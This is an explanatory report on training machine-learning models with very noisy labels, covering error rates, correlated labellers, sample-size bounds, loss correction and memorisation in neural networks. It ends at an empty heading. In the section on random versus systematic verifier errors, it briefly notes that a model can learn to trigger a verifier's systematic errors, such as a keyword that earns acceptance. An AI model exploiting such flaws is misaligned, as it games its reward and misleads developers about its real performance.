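# Learning from very noisy supervision: when it helps and when it harms

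## What counts as very noisy supervision?

In machine learning, supervision is the information about correct outputs that a model learns from. It usually comes as labels. A person, a program or another model attaches an answer to each input, and training adjusts the model until its outputs resemble those answers. Some of the answers are wrong, and researchers call these errors label noise. Song, Kim and colleagues (2020) report in *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* that between 8.0% and 38.5% of labels in real datasets are wrong. Supervision is very noisy when its answers are only somewhat better than guesses.

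In this report, a clean label is a target we can assume is correct, usually because it came from an expert or an exact check. A weak label comes from a source that errs often, such as a crowd worker, a simple rule or a smaller model.

### How models learn from targets

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. For each training example, a loss function measures how far the network's output is from the target, and a training algorithm called gradient descent shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This procedure treats right and wrong targets the same way, so wrong targets move the parameters too.

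Developers first pretrain a large language model to predict the next word across a very large body of text, where the text itself supplies the targets. They then fine-tune it, which means they continue training it on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want.

For qualities such as tone or helpfulness, nobody can write down a single correct answer, so developers collect comparisons. As Lambert (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a person picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict such picks, and developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The score is a proxy, an easily measured stand-in for what developers actually want.

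Mathematics and programming allow automatic checks. The model writes several attempts at a problem, and a verifier, which is a program or another model, gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0, for instance by comparing the final answer with a key or running the code against tests. Training then makes the attempts that beat the group's average more likely. The method assumes the verifier is right. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of what happens when it is wrong.

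### Measuring the noise

For a label with two possible values, the flip rate *e* is the probability that the label is wrong. At *e* = 0.5, the labels carry no information. Describing a verifier's errors often takes two rates, because it may accept wrong answers (false positives) and reject right ones (false negatives) at different rates. Gupta and Joshi measure the remaining signal as 1 minus the false-positive rate minus the false-negative rate. If both rates equal *e*, this is 1 − 2*e*.

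The same quantity leads to the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the part of a target that depends on the truth with the part that varies for other reasons. Write the two possible answers as +1 and −1, and suppose that errors strike at random. A case whose true answer is +1 then gets the label +1 with probability 1 − *e* and −1 with probability *e*, so its average label is 1 − 2*e*. Each label is therefore (1 − 2*e*) times the truth, plus a fluctuation that averages zero. If the two answers are equally common, the truth-dependent part has variance (1 − 2*e*)², the fluctuation has variance 4*e*(1 − *e*), and the signal-to-noise ratio is

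(1 − 2*e*)² / 4*e*(1 − *e*).

The signal-to-noise ratio is about 1.8 at *e* = 0.1, and noise overtakes signal near *e* = 0.15. The ratio falls to 0.19 at *e* = 0.3 and 0.01 at *e* = 0.45, so going from 30% to 45% wrong labels weakens the supervision far more than it sounds. The next section covers how many extra labels are needed to compensate. No standard threshold separates noisy from very noisy supervision, but "very noisy" seems fair from about *e* = 0.3, where the noise outweighs the signal five to one.

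Numeric targets work in much the same way. In the simplest case, Song and colleagues write the target as the true value plus a random amount unrelated to the input. The ratio is then the variance of the true values divided by the variance of that random amount.

### Which labels go wrong

A single error rate doesn't show how errors are distributed across examples and classes. Under symmetric noise, every example has the same chance of a wrong label, and all the wrong classes are equally likely. Experimenters like symmetric noise because they can produce it with a few lines of code, but Cordeiro and Carneiro consider it unlikely to represent realistic conditions (*A Survey on Deep Learning with Noisy Labels*, 2020).

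In class-dependent noise, examples are mislabeled as similar classes, such as trucks as automobiles, birds as planes, or a handwritten 7 as a 1. A table of the probabilities that true class *i* receives label *j* describes this noise completely. Within a class, however, every example has the same chance of being mislabeled.

Input-dependent noise violates that last assumption, because hard examples are mislabeled more often than easy ones. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) produces this noise by degrading images and having a pool of classifiers label them. In one dog photograph, the fur and snout fade as the contrast is lowered, until only a silhouette that looks like a black cat remains. Two popular methods for training on noisy labels failed on some noise of this sort but coped with a comparable amount of noise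 from fallible raters. A method's results at "30% noise" are therefore of little use without a description of the noise.

A second distinction, between random and systematic errors, comes from measurement science. The JCGM, the international committee that writes the field's standard vocabulary, defines random errors as those that vary unpredictably across repeated measurements, and systematic errors as those that stay constant or vary predictably. It generally assumes that random errors average zero.

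*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to verifiers. The probability of a random error depends only on whether the answer is truly correct. Systematic errors also depend on other features of the question or answer, as when a verifier accepts any response that contains a certain keyword, and a model can learn to trigger or avoid them. This definition counts class-dependent noise with fixed rates as random, which is slightly too generous, because if more than half of all 7s were labeled 1, no amount of averaging would recover the correct label.

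The last distinction is between resampled and persistent noise. Training often passes over the same examples repeatedly. Noise is resampled if each pass draws new errors, and persistent if a wrong target stays wrong throughout. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise (2026)* illustrates the difference with an example that has a 51% chance of being positive. If its label is drawn only once, it might come out positive, and the model must then treat a near toss-up as a confident example and bend its decision boundary to fit. If every pass draws a new label, the example pulls the boundary one way in some passes and the other way in others.

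People who label data nearly always produce persistent noise, since they label each item once. Resampled noise is mostly added deliberately by researchers. For example, Huang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization*, flip a small share of the labels anew at every training step. (Their signal-to-noise ratio describes the inputs, not the targets.) If a model sees each example only once, the distinction disappears. In reinforcement learning, both kinds can occur together, because an AI judge's verdicts may vary from one attempt to the next, while a wrong answer key causes the same grading error on a question every time.

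### Two labellers who are each right 70% of the time

Suppose the task is to decide whether a product review is favourable. Labeller A mislabels 30% of reviews at random. Labeller B labels plain reviews correctly but takes every sarcastic one literally, and 30% of the reviews are sarcastic. Both have a flip rate of 0.3, so a spot check that counted only mistakes could not distinguish them.

Suppose three people like A, who make mistakes independently, take a majority vote. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. Larger panels of people like A are even more accurate, but a panel of people like B is only as accurate as B alone.

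| Voters | Majority right, labellers like A | Majority right, labellers like B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 70% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 70% |
| 21 | 97.4% | 70% |
| 101 | over 99.99% | 70% |

Spiekermann, in *Jury theorems*, traces the left-hand result to Condorcet, who showed in 1785 that a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows, provided that the voters are competent and independent. Whether the majority is right about a review depends on the error rate on that review. For labellers like A, the rate is 0.3 on every review, which is below a half, so with enough votes the majority is almost certain to be right on each. For labellers like B, it is 0 on plain reviews and 1 on sarcastic ones, so more votes on a sarcastic review only repeat the same wrong label.

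Training on one label per input has a similar averaging effect, but over similar inputs instead of over voters. A's labels for sarcastic reviews are mostly correct, with mistakes scattered among them. B mislabels sarcastic reviews consistently, so the better a model learns B's labels, the more reliably it will misclassify those reviews.

Real labellers fall between A and B. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine language models from seven families whether one sentence in a pair implies the other, contradicts it, or does neither, and took the majority view of 100 people as the truth. Each model was wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs, close to the rate in the example above. If their errors had been independent, the models' majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

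Kohli expresses the loss as a number of effective votes, *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*), where *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. The panel counts as *k* independent votes if *φ* = 0 and as a single vote if *φ* = 1. The measured correlation was 0.391, so nine judges count as 2.18 independent votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence (2026)* reports about 3.5 effective votes for a different panel of ten, where changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors.

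### Where very noisy targets come from, and what they cost

Cordeiro and Carneiro trace label noise to four causes: too little information to decide (such as a blurred scan), mistakes by experts, disagreement among experts, and recording errors, such as a stray click. Which cause is most common depends a good deal on where the labels come from.

Human comparisons of model responses are among the more expensive sources of supervision. Lambert estimates that each one costs $1 or more, and sometimes over $10. The annotators for *HREF (2024)*, a test of how well models follow instructions, were native English speakers with degrees who had passed a qualifying test. They spent about three minutes on each comparison, but their agreement still ranged from about 60% to 74%, depending on the type of task. *TaP (2025)* reports agreement near 80%. On requests that came mainly from real users, *Diverging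 Preferences (2024)* found chance-corrected agreement of only 0.27 and 0.39 in two datasets, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Annotators' error rate can be estimated from how often they agree, assuming that a right answer exists and that they make mistakes independently. If two annotators each miss the right answer with probability *e*, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability (1 − *e*)² + *e*². *Towards Data-Centric RLHF (2024)* cites 73% agreement for general instructions, which corresponds to an *e* of about 0.16. The assumption is doubtful, though. Some disagreement reflects differences of taste rather than mistakes, which makes the estimate too high, but errors that annotators share never show up as disagreement, which makes it too low.

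The second problem is worse for AI annotators. Kohli's panel shows why their agreement with each other shouldn't be read as accuracy. In *TaP* they agreed more than 90% of the time, which by the same formula would make them far more accurate than people.

| Source of targets | Rough cost of one | Rough error | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text found next to images on the web | Almost nothing | About 20% wrong in one set of food photographs | Cordeiro and Carneiro |
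| Human comparison of two responses | $1 to over $10 | People agree on roughly 60–80% of pairs | Lambert; *HREF*; *TaP* |
| Verdict of an AI judge | Under $0.01 | 28–36% wrong on sentence pairs that often divide people | Lambert; Kohli |
| Rule that checks a mathematical answer | A little computing time | Rejects 10.4% of right answers, accepts no wrong ones | Gupta and Joshi |
| AI verifier on the same mathematics problems | One call to a model | Accepts 33.6% of wrong answers, rejects 16.2% of right ones | Gupta and Joshi |

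These rates come from tasks of different difficulty, so they indicate orders of magnitude but don't support a ranking. Two other sources are at opposite ends of the price range. A smaller or older model can label data at negligible cost, with an error rate that depends almost entirely on the task. Recording brain activity is expensive because it requires a scanner or electrodes and a willing participant, and most of the recorded signal is unrelated to the quantity a model should learn.

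A buyer of any such signal needs to know how strong it is, whether its errors are random, and what it costs. The buyer can measure its strength by counting how often it disagrees with a modest set of clean labels. Checking where those disagreements fall, and whether several labellers get the same items wrong, helps show whether the errors are random. The cost should include the repeat votes that a weak signal needs.

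The answers can conflict. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is "high-noise and low-bias", while AI data is low-noise and high-bias. At the prices above, one human comparison costs as much as a hundred or more AI verdicts. If the errors of both were random, the hundred verdicts together would be much more reliable than the one comparison. To the extent that the AI verdicts share the same errors, the hundred are worth only a few independent ones.

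## How much does one very noisy label teach?

A label with a 30% chance of being wrong still carries information about the right answer, so a large set of such labels can replace a smaller set of clean ones. If errors are random and the flip rate *e* is below one half, it takes roughly 1/(1 − 2*e*)² noisy labels to match one clean label. That is 6.25 noisy labels at *e* = 0.3, 25 at *e* = 0.4 and 100 at *e* = 0.45.

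### Why the right answer still wins

Take one input, and let *p* be the probability that its true label is +1. For a clear-cut input, *p* is close to 0 or 1; for an ambiguous one, such as a blurred scan, it is somewhere in between. A noisy +1 can arise in two ways: the truth is +1 and the labeller reports it correctly, or the truth is −1 and the labeller gets it wrong. The probability of a noisy +1 is therefore

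(1 − *e*)*p* + *e*(1 − *p*) = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*.

Subtracting one half gives the margin, which is the distance from a toss-up:

noisy probability − ½ = (1 − 2*e*)(*p* − ½).

As long as *e* is below one half, the factor 1 − 2*e* is positive, so the noise shrinks the more likely class's lead without reversing it. At *e* = 0.4, for example, an input that is 90% likely to be positive gets a positive label 58% of the time.

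The same algebra applies to whole decision rules. *Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) showed that, at noise rate *e*, a rule that is wrong on a share *r* of inputs disagrees with a share *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*r* of the noisy labels. At *e* = 0.4, rules with true error rates of 5% and 10% disagree with 41% and 42% of the labels. The better rule still disagrees with fewer labels, but the learner must detect a gap of one percentage point instead of five. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) points out that this ordering holds even if no available rule is perfect.

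### The price in labels

An average over *n* independent labels fluctuates by an amount proportional to 1/√*n*, so detecting a gap half as wide takes four times as many labels. Random noise with flip rate *e* multiplies every gap by 1 − 2*e*, so it multiplies the number of labels needed by about 1/(1 − 2*e*)². The effective sample size of *n* noisy labels is therefore about (1 − 2*e*)²*n* clean labels. Ten thousand labels are about as informative as 100 clean labels at *e* = 0.45, and as 400 at *e* = 0.4.

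Angluin and Laird illustrated the problem with a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers by watching luggage searches. The searchers sometimes miss a stash, or arrest an innocent traveller in whose bag someone else has hidden contraband. Suppose the official chooses among *N* candidate rules, one of which is perfect, and picks the one that disagrees with the fewest search results. To get a true error rate below *t*, with a probability of failure no greater than *δ*, it is enough to see

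*n* = 2 ln(2*N*/*δ*) / (*t*²(1 − 2*e*)²)

travellers. In the original example the official accepts 20% error and wants to be 98% sure. With 1,000 candidate rules, the formula gives about 3,600 travellers at *e* = 0.3, 14,400 at *e* = 0.4 and 57,600 at *e* = 0.45. The number of rules matters much less than the noise, because it enters through a logarithm: a million rules would need only 60% more travellers than a thousand.

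If the searches were always right, the official could discard any rule that failed even once, and about 55 travellers would be enough. The increase from 55 to 3,600 is far larger than 6.25-fold. Part of it comes from a loose formula, since Laird soon found a bound that grows with 1/*t* instead of 1/*t*². The rest is a real effect of noise, because a single noisy label can't refute a rule the way a clean one can.

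The size of this effect depends on how clear-cut the inputs are. Estimating *p* for one kind of input to a given precision takes

1 + *e*(1 − *e*) / ((1 − 2*e*)² *p*(1 − *p*))

times as many noisy labels as clean ones. For a toss-up (*p* = ½) this equals 1/(1 − 2*e*)² exactly, but at *p* = 0.95 and *e* = 0.3 it is about 29 instead of 6.25. The simple rule is thus optimistic about noisy labels when the true answers are nearly certain. It is more dependable for comparing two noisy sources with each other.

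### Counting in bits

Information theory offers another way to value a label. The uncertainty of a coin that lands heads with probability *e* is

*H*(*e*) = −*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*)

bits. A clean answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question provides 1 bit, and a noisy answer provides 1 − *H*(*e*) bits.

| Flip rate *e* | Margin left, 1 − 2*e* | Noisy labels per clean label, 1/(1 − 2*e*)² | Bits per label, 1 − *H*(*e*) | Labels per bit |
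|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.531 | 1.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 0.278 | 3.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 6.25 | 0.119 | 8.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 25 | 0.029 | 34 |
| 0.45 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.0072 | 138 |
| 0.49 | 0.02 | 2,500 | 0.00029 | 3,466 |

The two counts differ by a factor of 1.35 at *e* = 0.3 and 1.38 at *e* = 0.45, so the factor barely changes once the noise is heavy. Near *e* = ½, a label carries approximately (1 − 2*e*)²/(2 ln 2) bits, so the number of labels per bit is approximately 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.39 times 1/(1 − 2*e*)². The ln 2 comes from measuring in bits instead of natural logarithms, and the 2 from the fact that a slightly biased coin carries information equal to about half the square of its bias. Both counts therefore depend on the square of the margin, 1 − 2*e*, and the choice between them hardly matters for very noisy labels.

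At *e* = 0.3, any scheme can extract at most one bit per 8.4 labels. Using nine labels to vote on a single question gives the right answer only 90.1% of the time. Getting close to the limit requires spreading the labels over many related questions whose answers constrain one another, as in an error-correcting code. A model that fits one rule to many inputs benefits similarly.

### Numeric targets

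The number of extra labels needed to offset noise is easier to derive for numeric targets. If each target is the true value plus independent noise with mean zero and variance *σ*², the average of *n* targets has a mean squared error of *σ*²/*n*. Fitting a linear model with *d* coefficients by least squares gives an average squared error of *dσ*²/*n* at the training inputs, provided that the true relationship is linear. If one measuring device's noise has ten times the standard deviation of another's, it takes a hundred times as many readings to reach the same accuracy.

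Two-way labels follow the same law. Dividing a label of +1 or −1 by 1 − 2*e* gives a reading that is correct on average, and its variance is the noise-to-signal ratio, the inverse of the signal-to-noise ratio from the previous section. The number of noisy labels needed to match one clean label is 1 plus this variance, which equals 1/(1 − 2*e*)².

Averaging does not reduce an error shared by all the targets. If readings are too high by *b* on average, the average of *n* readings has a mean squared error of *b*² + *σ*²/*n*, and extra readings reduce only the second term. With *σ* = 1 and *b* = 0.1, the two terms are equal at 100 readings, and beyond that the offset accounts for most of the error.

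### Correcting the loss for noise

Training on noisy labels minimises the average loss against those labels, when the developer wants a low average loss against the truth. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, showed how to change the loss so that the two averages agree. Write ℓ(*y*) for the loss of a prediction when the label is *y*. With equal flip rates for both classes, the replacement is

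corrected loss(*y*) = [(1 − *e*) ℓ(*y*) − *e* ℓ(−*y*)] / (1 − 2*e*).

The formula comes from solving two equations, which express the average noisy loss for a true positive and for a true negative as mixtures of ℓ(+1) and ℓ(−1) in known proportions. The solution is the corrected loss, called the backward correction. *A Theory of Learning with Corrupted Labels* (van Rooyen and Williamson, 2018) extends the method to other kinds of corruption by writing the noise as a table of probabilities and inverting it.

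Suppose *e* = 0.3 and the loss is simply 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise.

| | Label agrees with prediction | Label disagrees | Average if prediction is right | Average if prediction is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Corrected loss | −0.75 | 1.75 | 0 | 1 |

A right prediction agrees with the label 70% of the time, so its average corrected loss is 0.7 × (−0.75) + 0.3 × 1.75 = 0. For a wrong prediction the average is 1. Both averages are the same as with clean labels, so the correction removes the bias in the loss, but it adds no information. The two possible values are now 2.5 apart instead of 1, which raises the variance from 0.21 to 1.31, a factor of 6.25, which is again 1/(1 − 2*e*)².

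In this example, the corrected loss is the ordinary loss minus 0.3, divided by 0.4, so both losses rank classifiers in the same order. The correction does, however, change predicted probabilities. A flexible model trained on noisy labels with the usual logarithmic loss will learn to give an example that is certainly positive a probability of 0.7, and the corrected loss moves that back towards 1.

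### When ignoring the noise is close to optimal

So far every input has had the same flip rate. Angluin and Laird gave a small example in which the rate varies. There are two kinds of input, *a* (10% of cases) and *b* (90%), and both are truly positive. The labeller is wrong on 60% of *a* and 48% of *b*, or 49.2% overall. The correct rule therefore disagrees with 49.2% of the labels, but a rule that calls *a* negative disagrees with only 47.2%. A learner that picks the rule with the fewest disagreements will end up with the wrong one, however many labels it collects. To prevent this, the flip rate has to be below one half on each kind of input, not just on average.

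Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, turned this observation into a measure called relative signal strength. For two classes, it is the noisy margin divided by the true margin at a given input:

(noisy probability − ½) / (true probability − ½),

or zero if the two margins have opposite signs. With a single flip rate, the relative signal strength is 1 − 2*e* everywhere. With more classes, the calculation compares the leading class's lead over each rival under noisy and clean labels, and takes the smallest ratio. For instance, if the second of three classes is certainly correct but labellers choose the three classes with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the smallest lead is 0.6 − 0.3, and the relative signal strength is 0.3.

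Now suppose the relative signal strength is above some level *κ* on all but a share *w* of inputs. Zhu and colleagues measured success by excess error, meaning the error rate beyond that of the best possible classifier. They proved that for any learning method there is a problem of this kind on which the expected excess error is at least

*w*(*K* − 1)/*K* + *c*/(*κ*√*n*),

where *K* is the number of classes and *c* is a constant. They also proved that a learner who ignores the noise, and just picks the classifier with the fewest disagreements, has an expected excess error of at most

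*w* + *C*√(*V*/*n*)/*κ*,

where *V* measures how rich the set of available classifiers is and *C* hides a logarithmic factor.

The first term in each bound comes from inputs where the labels are too weak or point to the wrong class, and more labels don't reduce it. The second term shrinks with more labels, but dividing by *κ* means the learner needs 1/*κ*² times as many. With *κ* = 1 − 2*e*, this is the rule from the start of the section. Van Rooyen and Williamson had earlier proved that noise multiplies the number of labels any algorithm needs by at least 1/(1 − 2*e*), even if the algorithm knows the flip rate. They could not say whether the gap between this factor and its square came from their upper or their lower bound. Zhu and colleagues have the squared factor in both bounds, at least for the worst problem with a given signal strength.

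The two review labellers from the previous section illustrate the terms. Labeller A makes random errors on 30% of reviews, so its relative signal strength is 0.4 on every review. The first term is therefore zero, and the excess error shrinks to zero as the number of labels grows. Labeller B has full signal on plain reviews and none on the 30% that are sarcastic, so *w* = 0.3. A learner who ignores the noise ends up with about 30% error. A learner who somehow knew which reviews were sarcastic, and guessed on those, would reach the lower bound of 15%.

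Ignoring the noise does so well because the learner has only the noisy labels to learn from. B's labels would look the same in a world where sarcastic reviews were favourable, so any method that classified those reviews correctly in one world would misclassify them in the other. The best remaining strategy is to predict the noisy labels accurately, which works only if the most common label is the true one.

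How much a very noisy label teaches depends on the labellers. Zhu and colleagues estimated the relative signal strength of human labels for small photographs in ten classes. In the noisiest set, 40% of labels were wrong, but at most about 4% of the images fell in the region with no signal. A linear classifier trained on those uncorrected labels was right on 95.7% of test images, using image features that another model had learned without the labels. With ten classes, the right class only needs to receive more labels than each wrong class. If 80% of labels are wrong but the errors are evenly spread, the right class still gets 20% of the labels and each wrong class gets about 9%.

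An adversary who chooses which labels to corrupt can do much more damage with the same number of errors, by concentrating them much as labeller B does. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) reports that in several such models, the error essentially cannot go below the noise rate. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026) gives an algorithm that gets close to that limit when only labels are corrupt. Diochnos analyses a weaker adversary, who is given a random 30% of the labels and chooses which of those to flip. If a perfect rule exists, learning is then no harder than with random noise, because no kind of input can end up with more than 30% wrong labels on average.

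### When correction still helps

The case for ignoring noise depends on the learner knowing nothing except the noisy data. A learner who also knows the flip rates can do better if they differ between classes. Suppose labellers call 40% of true positives negative but only 10% of true negatives positive. If an input is truly positive with probability *p*, the probability that it gets a positive label is 0.1 + 0.5*p*, which exceeds one half only when *p* is above 0.8. A learner who ignores the noise will therefore call every input with *p* between 0.5 and 0.8 negative, however many labels it trains on.

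Natarajan and colleagues proposed two remedies. One is the corrected loss with separate rates. If *e*₊ and *e*₋ are the flip rates of true positives and true negatives, the corrected loss for a positive label is

[(1 − *e*₋) ℓ(+1) − *e*₊ ℓ(−1)] / (1 − *e*₊ − *e*₋),

and the formula for a negative label swaps the signs. The other remedy is to weight mistakes by the label. In the example, an input with *p* = ½ gets a positive label 35% of the time, so the decision threshold should move from 50% to 35%. Giving mistakes on positive labels a weight of 0.65 and mistakes on negative labels a weight of 0.35 does this. Developers who don't know the rates can tune this single number on held-out data.

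With correction, a learner can even learn to recognize a class whose labels are mostly wrong, which averaging alone can't do. Suppose labellers call 60% of handwritten 7s a 1, but call only 10% of 1s a 7. They still label 40% of 7s correctly, so a learner who knows both flip rates can set the threshold for the label "7" halfway between 10% and 40%, at 25%. The method works whenever the two flip rates add up to less than 1. If they are equal, this is the same as requiring *e* to be below one half.

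Unequal noise rates do no harm on clear-cut inputs as long as each rate is below one half, because the most common label is still correct. Correction is therefore most useful for ambiguous inputs, badly mislabeled classes, and applications that need accurate probabilities.

The obvious way to estimate the flip rates is from a small clean sample. Angluin and Laird also showed how to bound a single flip rate, *e*, from noisy labels alone. If a perfect rule is among the candidates, it disagrees with a share *e* of the labels and every other rule disagrees with more, so the lowest disagreement rate estimates *e*. Without that assumption, a lowest rate of 40% could mean noisy labels or a poor set of rules.

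The upper bound also assumes that the available classifiers include the one that best predicts the noisy labels, and that the learner can find the classifier that disagrees with the fewest training labels. Angluin and Laird proved that this search is NP-complete even for simple rules that require every feature on a list to be present, so no known method is fast in every case.

Some practical methods cope badly with noisy labels. In *Classification with imperfect training labels*, Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018) simulated two overlapping classes in a ratio of nine to one and flipped 30% of the labels. Two standard methods, nearest neighbours and support vector machines, approached the lowest possible error rate of 7.0% as the data grew. Linear discriminant analysis did not, because it places its boundary using the average position and size of each labeled class, and about 79% of the examples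 with the rare label really belonged to the common class. Cannings and colleagues proved that the method usually fails this way unless the classes are equally common.

The bound is useful only if the number of labels is large compared with *V*, the richness of the set of classifiers. A large neural network trained from scratch can be rich enough to fit every wrong label individually, and then the label errors are no longer guaranteed to average out, as all of these results require.

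## How can a neural network learn when most labels are wrong?

A neural network can learn from mostly wrong labels if the right label is still the most common one for each kind of input, and if there are enough labels to detect that small lead. A large network can memorise wrong labels, but in practice the errors often average out because the network learns patterns shared by many examples before it learns the details of individual ones.

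### A hundred random labels for each clean one

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues kept a fixed set of correctly labeled images and added α randomly labeled examples for each one. Earlier experiments had replaced clean labels with wrong ones, so more noise also meant fewer clean labels. Adding examples instead separates the two effects. Some random labels are correct by chance. With ten classes and α = 100, about 11 of every 101 labels are correct, and each of the nine wrong classes gets about 10.

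On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a four-layer convolutional network trained at α = 100 still classified 91% of clean test images correctly. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy was above 85% at α = 10. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the right class was among the network's top five guesses more than 70% of the time at α = 5. Larger networks generally tolerated the noise better, and a single-layer network reached only about 40% accuracy on MNIST at α = 100.

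The network must have reached 91% accuracy by pooling labels across images that look alike, because counting the labels on each image separately would have been far less accurate. Each image appeared once with its right label and about 100 times with random ones. The right label therefore appeared, on average, only one more time than each other label, while chance shifted that difference by four or five in either direction. As a result, the most common label on an image was right only about 16% of the time.

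The margin rule from the previous section predicts how much data this takes. Dilution leaves a margin of 1/(1 + α), so the total number of labels needed should grow as (1 + α)². Only one in 1 + α of those labels is clean by design, so the number of clean labels needed should grow as 1 + α. Rolnick and colleagues needed about 2,000 clean labels to reach 90% accuracy on MNIST at α = 10 and about 10,000 at α = 50, a ratio of 5 compared with the predicted 51/11 ≈ 4.6. These label counts are approximate readings from curves, so the close match is partly luck, but the growth is clearly closer to 1 + α than to (1 + α)². At α = 100, the same rule predicts somewhat under 20,000 clean labels, which is fewer than MNIST's 60,000 training images.

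Rolnick and colleagues also skewed the wrong labels towards particular classes, at α = 20. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the favoured wrong class was almost as common as the right one. Wrong labels do most harm on inputs that resemble the ones the model has to classify. Randomly labeled photographs from a different dataset did about half as much damage as mislabeled CIFAR-10 images, and images of pure static did none.

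### How the errors cancel during training

Gradient descent usually averages the adjustments from a batch of examples before it changes the parameters. Correct labels on similar images push the parameters in similar directions, while random labels push them in unrelated directions. If there are α random labels for each correct one, the correct labels' total contribution in a batch of *B* examples grows in proportion to *B*/(1 + α), and the random labels' contribution grows in proportion to √*B*. When noise dominates, the batch size must therefore grow as (1 + α)² to keep the ratio between the two contributions constant.

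Rolnick and colleagues describe this as a fall in the effective batch size. In their experiments, larger batches made training more robust, and lower learning rates (smaller steps) worked better as noise increased. They also simulated an infinitely large batch, by replacing the random labels with their average effect on the loss. If the network gives class *k* the probability *p*ₖ, and there are *m* classes, this loss is proportional to

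−log *p*(true class) − (α/*m*) Σ log *p*ₖ.

The second term is smallest when all the classes are equally likely, so it pulls the probabilities closer together. At the minimum of the total loss, the right class has probability (1 + α/*m*)/(1 + α) and each wrong class has (α/*m*)/(1 + α), so the right class is still the most likely at any α. Accuracy in this simulation did not fall as α rose. The damage in the ordinary runs therefore came from random fluctuations, not from a change in the labels' average effect on training.

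*Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (Peng and Jin, 2025) measured the cancellation directly. The average cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, was 0.52 for adjustments from clean examples and about 0.001 for those from corrupted examples. With half the labels corrupted, doubling the batch size from 4 to 8 multiplied the clean part of the sum by 1.88 and the corrupted part by 1.45, close to the 2 and √2 expected from the argument above.

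They also trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with one random target word for every correct one. Training was unstable until they made the batches twelve times larger. With the noise, the model's average loss on clean text rose from 2.87 to 3.59. A perfect learner trained on the same data would give half its probability to random words, which halves the probability of the right word and adds ln 2 ≈ 0.69 to the loss. That accounts for nearly all of the measured rise of 0.72, so the model had learned the noise rate and lost very little of its ability to rank the words.

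Whether such noise reaches the output depends on how the model is used. A classifier reports only the most likely class, so random errors drop out when they are a minority, but a generator samples from what it has learned and reproduces them. Peng and Jin found that an image generator trained with half its class labels wrong produced the requested class only 41% of the time, down from 94%. They attribute this fragility to how little information a class label carries, but faithful copying of the labels would alone lower the figure to about 47%.

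### Networks can also memorise random labels

These results seem to conflict with an equally well-known one from *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and trained standard networks in the usual way. One network fitted all the training labels but scored only 9.8% on the test images, about the level of chance. With the true labels, the same network also fitted all the training labels, but scored about 86% on the test images. On ImageNet, a network fitted 95% of more than a million random labels.

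The capacity to memorise therefore doesn't determine whether a network will generalise. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, the experiment shows that guarantees based on the architecture alone are usually too weak to explain when deep networks generalise, not that these networks fail to do so.

In other experiments, Zhang and colleagues corrupted only some of the labels. The networks still fitted every training label, but test error rose steadily with the amount of noise instead of jumping to chance level. The networks had learned the real pattern as well as memorising the wrong labels.

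### Shared patterns come first

A linear model trained by gradient descent shows why the order matters. Split what it has to learn into independent directions, and let *λ* measure how strongly the training inputs vary along one of them. After training for a time *t*, the model has fitted a share

1 − e^(−*λt*)

of the target along that direction. A pattern common to many examples usually corresponds to a large *λ*. A feature that only distinguishes one example from its neighbours has a small one. Random label errors are spread over all the directions, and most directions are weak.

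If a strong direction has *λ* = 1 and a weak one has *λ* = 0.01, then at *t* = 5 the model has fitted 99% of the strong one and 5% of the weak one. By *t* = 500 it has fitted 99% of the weak one too, including any label errors along it. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) describes similar behaviour in deep linear networks, which learn the strongest correlations between inputs and outputs first and memorise noise late.

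Ordinary deep networks follow the same order, though the theory for them is less complete. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained a network from 100 different starting points, each time for a single pass over the data. On real images, the network classified many of the same examples correctly nearly every time, and others incorrectly. On random inputs, the differences between examples looked like chance. Real data thus contain easy examples that follow patterns the network finds almost immediately.

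Early stopping works because of this gap in timing. Developers monitor accuracy on held-out examples and keep the version of the model from before that accuracy starts to fall. The held-out labels can also be noisy if their errors are random, because the better version will still match more of them on average.

Early stopping can prevent a model from learning rare but correct examples, because the model also learns these late and they can look just like mistakes. It also doesn't protect against systematic errors. If every sarcastic review has the wrong label, the errors form a shared pattern that the model may learn early.

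### When fitting the noise is harmless

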